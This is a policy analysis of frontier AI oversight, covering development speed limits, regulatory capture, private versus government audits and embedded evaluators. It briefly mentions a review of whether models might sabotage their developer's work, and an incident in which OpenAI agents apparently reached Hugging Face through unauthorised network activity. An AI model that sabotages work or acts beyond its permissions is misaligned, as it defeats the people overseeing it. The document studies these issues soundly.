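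Regular reports also become less useful if development accelerates. SB 53 normally requires a summary of internal risks every three months. If a company produced a new generation of models every six weeks, it could develop two generations between summaries. AI tools could help officials read reports faster, but companies would have tools that were at least as good, and usually better.

At that point, the remaining option is to slow development, for example with the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes. If each new model must wait 90 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most about four such steps a year, however fast the models work. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which allows about 26 steps a year.

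The limit applies only to the number of steps, so a company could still make a very large advance in one of them. It could also keep using its previous model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers even 60 to 90 days too fast. According to Common Dreams, two researchers at the AI Futures Project go further and argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. If they are right, extra time helps only when researchers use it to develop better tests.

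The SAFE AI Act would limit speed more directly by allowing CAISI to require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. If people had to understand and approve each major step, development could move no faster than they could review it. This requirement would also give up some of the benefits of faster research, and would be hard to enforce if staff simply approved whatever the AI suggested.

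### Fast powers have costs too

Powers that let officials act quickly can also let them act badly. Khan observes that an "adaptive" regulator also has discretion. If it keeps changing its standards, the companies with the most technical knowledge have constant opportunities to influence them. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. This takes time, but it lets outsiders find mistakes and object to favouritism.

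Investors also need to know roughly what the rules will be. Suppose a company earns $50bn a year from one model and the government orders it to stop offering that model for 60 days. The company would lose about $8bn in revenue. If investors thought such an order could come at any time and for any reason, they would demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere. This could delay useful projects as well as dangerous ones.

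A government with no written rules can be even less predictable, as when the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. With a published trigger, investors would at least know what could lead to a halt. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they would limit emergency orders to serious and immediate dangers and provide due process.

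A regulator could use a faster procedure for emergencies than for ordinary rule changes. It could issue an emergency halt within hours, but the order would expire after a few weeks unless the regulator published its reasons and a court could review them. It could change ordinary thresholds on a fixed schedule, such as once or twice a year, after public comment. Companies would have time to plan, and the regulator could still respond to a crisis. If AI began to change greatly between reviews, the schedule would be too slow, and the regulator would have to rely on emergency orders for decisions that deserve more public debate.

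## Will AI companies capture the bodies that oversee them?

AI companies have the motive and the means to steer their regulators, and their objections have helped soften some proposed rules. Nobody has shown that the companies control an AI regulator, though most such regulators are too new for anyone to tell. The risk of capture is a good reason to design oversight carefully, but a weaker reason to do without it, because the companies would then write the rules themselves.

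### Why industries win rules that suit them

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The American airline regulator, for example, had not allowed a single new main-route airline since its creation in 1938. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors and lets five AI companies charge each of their 50 million customers $10 more a year. Each company gains $100m a year and can sensibly spend millions on lobbyists, but no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $10. The same logic works against safety rules. If a rule costs each company $100m and slightly reduces a risk to everyone else, the companies will again care more about the rule than anyone it protects does.

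Regulators also depend on companies for facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, and that in AI those experts mostly work for the dominant companies. It warns that rushing to regulate makes capture more likely. A company can exploit this dependence by withholding information or sending more than officials can read, and researchers call both tactics information capture.

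Cultural capture can happen without deception, because officials who share the companies' background, friends or assumptions may come to see problems as the companies do. For example, a supervisor who spent ten years building models may ask how a model can be released safely but forget to ask whether it should be released.

Capture is easy to allege, because almost every rule pleases some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore proposed a standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser has to define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. By this standard, a regulator is not captured merely because it is lazy or mistaken, or because it adopts a company's good idea.

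### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, created its first independent commission of inquiry to investigate. The ten members included doctors, lawyers, scientists and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. The commission's 2012 report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented.

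The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its staff knew much less about reactors than TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. The commission found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave the company no specific order to prepare.

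This was part of a longer pattern. In the early 1990s, Japanese regulators told power companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. After new earthquake guidelines in 2006, operators had to recheck their older plants. TEPCO privately postponed its final report to January 2016, and NISA accepted the delay. NISA also knew about precautions the United States had ordered at American plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not pass them on. The commission thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

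The commission concluded that NISA's lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture, and that NISA had avoided its responsibilities by letting companies apply rules voluntarily. The case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the public interest in avoiding a meltdown is clear, the regulators repeatedly put off precautions, and the power companies lobbied against stricter rules.

It is less clear how much of the failure the lobbying caused. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that government and business alike had embraced nuclear power after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and he also blamed a reluctance to question authority. A government that wanted reactors for its own reasons might have regulated TEPCO leniently even without the lobbying. Governments have similar reasons to be lenient with AI developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend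 on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with an independent one in 2012, but criticism continued. Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked in the commission's secretariat, called the new standards "homework style" because the regulator sets tasks and a plant counts as safe once its operator completes them (International House of Japan, 2026). Shiina preferred the American approach, which sets an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leaves the method to the operator. An AI developer could also complete every required test and still release a dangerous model. But a regulator that sets only an objective needs more expertise, because it must judge whether the company's method works.

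### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the channels through which AI companies can influence policy. It draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
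|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for research or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting critics from outside the industry as out of date |
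| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |

AI companies can set the agenda by steering a debate into engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows better than anyone else and can always produce more of. Focusing on engineering details also shuts out groups that have a stake in the decision but no engineers.

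Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. This is only mildly reassuring, because there was little regulation to capture at the time. Wei and colleagues also did not choose their interviewees at random, and they collected descriptions of influence but did not measure what it achieved.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But they count contested readings of copyright, privacy and labour law as a mechanism of capture. A company can break a law without influencing the people who enforce it, so many of these instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. Birhane and colleagues also say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

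Companies' influence through public comments on proposed rules can be measured more directly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from American agencies. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses. This suggests that companies were not swamping officials with technical evidence, since in that case their comments should have cited the most sources.

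This is evidence against one form of information capture, but citations are a poor measure of influence. A company may persuade an official in a single private meeting, or with a figure that nobody else has. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Comments also don't show what a company left out. Withholding or selectively releasing information came up in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, while flooding officials with information came up in only one.

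### Money, jobs and bills in 2025 and 2026

Companies have spent much more on politics since those interviews. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76m in 2024 and about $3m in 2025. Election spending is far larger. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100m. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

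But AI companies do not all want the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Stigler's logic is also weaker when voters pay attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business does best on issues the public ignores. AI drew public attention in the 2026 midterms, when candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's safety, according to WilmerHale. Technical questions, such as how to define a reportable incident, will attract much less attention, so companies will probably have more influence over them.

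Companies can also seek favour with a government directly. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. Subpoenas could help establish whether companies received anything in return, which the donations alone do not show.

People move between AI companies and governments. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded what is now UK AISI, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government for two years after leaving office. He had left in July 2024, so only nine months remained, and the committee had no power to punish a breach. In the other direction, former company researchers now work at UK AISI and CAISI, which could hardly test models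 well without them.

Companies also help write the laws. The Signal (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic instead asked for amendments and got several. The final bill no longer created a new state office for frontier models, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

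Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 a year later. That law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic already did. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said a company may support such a law to make competitors match its existing practices. The law could still serve the public, since a careful company has the same reason to want a rule that binds its less careful rivals. An endorsement is therefore poor evidence of capture. The changes made to a bill before the company supported it are more revealing.

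### Did industry capture the June 2026 executive order?

President Trump's June 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days for its early review of a powerful model. The draft, which the industry and David Sacks opposed, allowed 90, so critics could reasonably suspect capture.

| What Carpenter and Moss require | Evidence | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| A defined public interest | The order aims to find dangerous hacking abilities early, so that defenders can prepare | Yes |
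| A shift away from that interest | The review period fell from 90 days to 30, which the Congressional Research Service warns may be too short | Partly |
| Industry intent and action behind the shift | Companies objected, and Trump then delayed signing | Partly |

The shorter period could benefit the public because the scheme is voluntary, and more developers might join if it delays them by only a month. Having access to every important model for 30 days could be worth more than having access to half of them for 90 days.

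The companies' objections also do not prove that the companies caused the change. The administration already opposed measures that might slow American developers in competition with China, so it might have shortened the period even if the companies had said nothing. The public record therefore does not establish capture. Internal drafts, emails and meeting records could settle the question, and congressional committees will be able to demand many of them from January.

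Outsiders will rarely be able to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because most of the evidence is private. The Fukushima commission came close, but only after a disaster and with parliament's authority behind it. A lack of proof that a regulator has been captured is therefore weak evidence that it is independent.

### Too much regulation or too little?

People who warn about capture often fear opposite things. Some think large companies will use strict rules to keep out competitors. Others think the companies will keep the rules weak.

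The case that rules help large companies starts with the cost of compliance, which takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Spending $5m a year on audits and lawyers would use 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50bn, but 10% at one that earns $50m. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that rules can favour large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

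Frontier AI is different because entry is already expensive. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $5m duty would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1bn run. A licence that officials could refuse would be a much more serious barrier, because money alone would not guarantee entry.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because frontier companies could capture it. It adds that AI threatens the income of other powerful groups, including lawyers, teachers, health companies and the media. These groups could press an AI regulator to protect their jobs, even if AI would serve the public better. This would distort policy in a similar way to capture, though it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition because these groups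 are not the regulated industry.

Size thresholds, such as the $500m of revenue in SB 53, are one way to spare small companies from having to hire a compliance department. But a threshold can miss a dangerous small developer, and it gives companies an incentive to stay just below it. Mehta's proposed sliding scale would spare small and open-source projects without a sudden jump in requirements.

Companies can also lobby over where thresholds are set. Wei and colleagues report that companies tried to weaken the EU AI Act by raising the computing threshold for advanced models and widening the exemption for open-source ones. Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for an exemption that would have covered Mistral, the French AI company he had co-founded.

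Most of the AI evidence so far fits the fear that companies will get weak rules better than the fear that they will use rules against competitors. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak regulation or none, and only three interviews discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Leading the Future campaigns against strict state laws, and the industry objected to a longer federal review. This could change if governments introduce licences, which would give established companies something valuable to protect.

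It matters which fear is right because the remedies conflict. Lighter rules would reduce the advantage of large companies but would also satisfy an industry that wants weak rules. Stricter rules would do the reverse. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes how companies can exploit this confusion by warning of capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate warnings are sincere. A warning from an interested party may still be correct, but policymakers should try a specific fix, such as exempting small developers, before abandoning the rule.

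### Which remedies work?

#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from certain industry jobs for some time after they leave government, so that they have less reason to favor firms that might hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners did grant more patents to the firms that later hired them. But the prospect of an industry job can also make officials stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill.

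A long ban would also make it harder to recruit AI experts. Someone who leaves a $1m-a-year job for two years at a testing institute, and then cannot return to industry for another year, loses a third year of that salary. A narrower rule would avoid this loss by letting former officials return to industry at once, but barring them from lobbying their old agency or working on any case they had handled. Mehta suggests a similar rule for company staff who advise overseers, who would have to step aside when their own employer's reports came up.

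#### Published contacts

Officials can publish a list of their meetings with companies, as senior European Commission officials already do. The Commission's register showed that 77% of these officials' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. Publishing meetings helps journalists notice an imbalance, but it does not give other groups more access to officials. One of the European experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought disclosure would help only slightly, and most of the others also doubted that transparency was enough. An agency could go further by reserving time for consumer groups and independent researchers before it drafts a rule, when companies often have the most influence.

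#### Independent funding

A regulator's budget should not depend on pleasing the companies it oversees. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly when a central fund paid them, although other changes happened at the same time. A compulsory charge, like the one New York will impose on large developers, is safer than a voluntary gift, because a developer cannot withhold it after a bad report.

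Even compulsory fees can give an industry some leverage. The FDA negotiates with drug companies over review deadlines each time Congress renews the fees that help to fund it. An AI law could reduce this risk by setting the fees with a permanent formula.

#### Public-interest groups with legal rights

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue. If a regulator quietly agreed to ignore a violation, the group could take the company to court itself. Companies might try to capture the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to let rival groups compete for its place.

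The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that civil society groups can provide useful evidence, but nobody has tried the complete arrangement on frontier AI. It would be hard to give such a group full access to a model's security details or to classified tests. A few members with security clearance could see that material, but they could not tell the public everything they found.

#### Several overseers at once

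A company has to work harder to capture several regulators than one. American banking provides unusually good evidence, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, so a bank with a lenient supervisor soon faced a stricter one.

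The study found no sign that state officials were lenient because they hoped for bank jobs. Concern for the local economy and differences in resources explained more of the gap. So a second overseer can correct the first one's leniency even when industry has not captured the first. In AI, the European Commission and the American states could correct for a lenient federal government. But overseers who rely on the same company documents and the same few experts may all make the same mistake, and each additional overseer adds to the companies' costs.

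### Is a captured regulator worse than none?

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves it better than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it. Suppose AI causes an expected $5bn of harm a year, and an independent regulator would prevent $2.5bn of it. If companies weaken the regulator until it prevents only $500m, the public loses $2bn of that benefit, but the regulator is still worth having if it costs less than $500m a year.

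The companies would also have more influence without a regulator. Under the White House Accord, they can meet to set the standards, and each chooses its own auditor. A captured agency might adopt the same standards, but it would leave records that a court, a journalist or a new Congress could examine. A later government could also reform that agency more quickly than build a new one.

Strong capture is most likely when the regulator's approval has value to the company. NISA's supervision gave people near Fukushima a reason to think someone independent had checked the plant. A captured AI regulator could do more damage if its approval also protected a developer from lawsuits, or if a developer needed its licence to compete. A reporting duty gives companies much less to gain from capture. Governments that issue approvals can limit the damage by letting victims sue even when the regulator has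 approved the model.

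## Who should inspect AI companies, governments or private auditors?

There are so few frontier developers that a government could probably inspect all of them itself. Most laws and proposals rely on private auditors instead, mainly because governments lack the staff. Either kind of inspector can help hold a company to account, but only if the company doesn't control the inspector and someone outside the company can act on a bad result.

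### Four ways to arrange an inspection

| | Government inspectors | Auditor hired by the developer | Auditor licensed by the government | Evaluator embedded in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector? | A public agency | The developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | The developer | Usually the developer, though a common fund is possible | Depends on the agreement |
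| What can the inspector see? | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the contract allows | At least the minimum in the licensing rules, if they set one | Roughly what an employee sees |
| Who reads the findings? | The agency | Executives and the board | The developer, and the agency if the rules say so | The developer, and others if the agreement allows |
| Who can act on them? | The agency, if it has the power | The developer | The developer, and the agency if it has power over developers | The developer |

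Suppose an inspector discovers, a week before release, that a model's safeguards against hacking fail once in every 200 attempts. A government inspector would report this to their agency, which could order a correction if it were the European Commission. An auditor hired by the developer, like the external auditors in the White House Accord, would tell the board, which might delay the release or might decide that one failure in 200 is acceptable.

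A licensed auditor may also work for the developer, but has more to lose by keeping quiet. If the licensing agency repeats the test and finds the failure, it can withdraw the auditor's licence. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the problem months earlier, when an engineer first mentioned it to a colleague. But the evaluator is there by invitation and can only try to persuade the company.

### How much can an audit establish?

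An auditor who spends three weeks sending prompts to a model learns much less than one who spends a year reading the company's records, but both might call their work an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to distinguish such audits.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
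| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between the documents and what staff really do |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
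| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections by several teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so these audits are much less useful for catching a dishonest company than a careless one. The top level is strict enough that rival countries might use it to verify a treaty.

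Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1m or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was practical. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

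They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might approve a company's main product while the company uses a riskier model internally. Or the product might have strong safeguards while the model's weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without those safeguards. OpenAI had never released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so an audit of its public products would probably have missed the danger.

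An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer gives a model new tools or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse after any important change. Experts have not agreed on which changes count as important, and a developer that decides for itself could keep an old certificate for a very different product.

### The case for private auditors under public rules

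Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep AI experts, and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. A government already regulates the technology and uses it for national security. If it were also the only inspector, nobody else could check its claims about which models are dangerous. This is a practical worry because the White House halted CAISSI's publications. It could not have silenced a private auditor as easily, though a developer might have used the auditor's contract to do so.

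*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments set minimum standards for private auditors' independence and competence, and punish negligent or misleading audits. A new "auditor of auditors" would inspect the audit firms and could revoke their credentials. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. As a non-profit outside the civil service, the new body could pay higher salaries than a government department. Several governments could appoint its board members, so that no single government controlled it.

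The plan does not settle who should pay. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Accountants have a rule of thumb that an audit firm's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited five frontier developers and had no other business would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. It could meet the limit by finding other clients, but only if it did not sell consulting to the developers it audits.

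Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so their employers could gain from a private audit market. They also know more than most people about what such audits can find. The possible gain to their employers is a reason to be careful about the claim that governments cannot do the work, but less of a reason to doubt the assurance levels.

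### Are there few enough developers for government inspectors?

Khan, the critic of OpenAI's blueprint, questions why the United States should build a private audit industry. The government already uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services that federal agencies buy, because there are too many services for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Khan argues that government inspectors could start sooner, would not depend on the companies for fees, and could work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

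The costs support this argument because they would be small for a national government. At $1m each, yearly AAL-2 audits of five developers would cost $5m, half of CAISSI's current appropriation. If AAL-3 inspections cost $4m each, five would cost $20m, the whole budget that the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the centre.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. A new private auditing industry would at first have to recruit from the same group, so it would not quickly solve the shortage of testers. It could offer higher pay, but so could a government that hired private specialists on contract.

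Khan is right that government inspectors would be more independent of the developers than private auditors, but they would be less independent of politicians. A president who wanted American companies to move fast could tell inspectors to go easy on them, or to be harsh with a company he disliked. Britain's experience with UK AISI suggests that a government institute can keep its scientific reputation, but UK AISI makes no regulatory decisions that ministers could interfere with.

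The number of inspections could also grow if developers release more versions and use more models internally, and Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private inspectors might then be reasonable. The figure of five companies depends on how frontier AI is defined. Brundage and colleagues count any general-purpose system less than a year behind the best, which would include more companies.

### Regulatory markets

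*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) offers a theory for licensing private inspectors. Gillian Hadfield studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Hadfield and Clark think governments are too slow to turn goals such as "safe" or "fair" into technical requirements, and that handing the job to industry is undemocratic. Engineers could set standards for steam boilers because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring program, and engineers who work for the companies have no mandate to decide.

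Their scheme would divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as the highest acceptable rate of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI system approves.
2. Private organisations develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences.
3. Every company covered by the rule has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor the company and penalise violations.
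4. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcome.

A private regulator would therefore do more than an auditor, who only checks a company against someone else's standard. It might, for instance, build software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. The earliest version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that regulators would not compete on how well they meet public goals. If two regulators both keep fraud below one payment in 10,000, but one charges $1m and the other $3m, banks can choose the cheaper one without harming the public. If the cheaper regulator lets fraud rise to five in 10,000, the government can see this in the banks' records and revoke that regulator's licence.

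This would work much less well for catastrophes, which are too rare for a clean record to prove much. A strict regulator and a lenient one could both go ten years without a disaster, and the lenient one would attract more customers. The government could tell them apart only by judging their methods, which would require the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every situation. For frontier AI, these markets look most promising for events that happen often enough to be counted, such as agents entering systems without permission.

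### Audit rules in American laws and bills

State legislatures have begun to write private audits into law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists where this legislation stood in October 2026.

| Text | Status | Who must have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No named body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
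| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | Auditors must register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Frontier developers, twice a year | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department |

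Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, while California will approve auditors without requiring anyone to use them. To earn California's approval, an organisation must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A developer could hire an approved organisation for its Illinois audit, but Illinois does not require this. Much will depend on how Illinois interprets "financially independent". An auditor who owns no shares in a developer but earns most of its income from that developer's fees would qualify under a narrow reading of the phrase but not a broad one.

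The Great American AI Act would license auditors, but with weak consequences for both developers and auditors. According to Transformer, a developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An auditor who carelessly missed an obvious fault therefore could not be sued, although CAISSI might withdraw its licence. Brundage and colleagues support some legal protection, because a small audit firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But they would limit it to auditors who follow good practice, and warn against leaving harms for which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

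The draft is unlikely to become law in its present form. Transformer reports that most Democrats found its override of state laws too broad, which left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

Kalkar and colleagues object that the frontier-audit measures focus almost entirely on catastrophic risks from a few developers. A company may use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and auditing the model's developer reveals little about whether the screening is fair. They want verifiers to also examine organisations that use AI. This would help people who face everyday harms, but far more organisations use AI than develop it. With a few hundred experts available, auditors would have to leave most ordinary uses to existing regulators, such as those that enforce employment law.

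### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The pledges Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 could give outsiders better access than any of these laws. An embedded evaluator who could see network records might have asked about OpenAI's strange traffic in May, before the agents reached Hugging Face, whereas a yearly auditor would probably have arrived too late.

Anthropic has since joined with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. But Kalkar and colleagues report disputes over whether embedded evaluators may publish their findings, and doubts about whether they will have enough time and information. Publication matters because the evaluators have no power to stop the company. If they need its permission to publish, the company can keep their warnings from everyone else.

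A company could give private auditors more power without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a contract that would let an outsider make the decision to stop, and note that bank supervision began as an agreement among banks before it became law. Anthropic could, for example, sign a published contract that lets an auditor halt a training run for 14 days. The contract would be stronger if the company had to give a year's notice before ending it, because otherwise the company could cancel it just as the auditor was about to use it.

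Long stays could also bring evaluators too close to the company's staff. According to research cited by Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators and developers already share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows how delegation can go wrong even under a regulator with strong legal powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to FAA staff. In the 2000s it introduced a system under which Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers. Fewer than 50 FAA staff supervised the about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

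Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know about or fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

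In its final report, published in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transport committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

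The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the certification system still did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. By then, Congress had passed a law that gave the FAA a say in choosing these representatives and penalised managers who interfered with their work.

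Brundage and colleagues conclude that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest, and that auditors should not rely on a company's own statements. But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The change in who chose the representatives probably made the problem worse, as did the FAA's inability to notice what they left out. An AI auditor from an outside firm would be more independent than Boeing's representatives were, but an agency that merely filed the auditor's reports would be no better informed than the FAA was.

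### When does delegation keep a company accountable?

A government can delegate the technical work of an inspection without giving up control of it. To do so, it probably needs five safeguards:

1. **An auditor the developer did not choose.** A public body should assign the auditor and pay from a common fund. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest after a reform that included both changes.
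2. **A legal right to information.** Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor struggled to examine an unemployment benefits system because the agency, which relied on an outside software company for the data, did not supply it reliably. An AI auditor should be able to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and the developer should not be able to treat that as a pass.
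3. **A complete report to the authorities.** The regulator should receive the auditor's full findings directly. The public can receive a shorter version that protects trade secrets and security details, but the developer should not decide what the regulator reads.
4. **Enough public experts to recheck the work.** They do not need to repeat every test, but they should repeat some without warning. If the regulator cannot do this, it will not know when an auditor has missed something.
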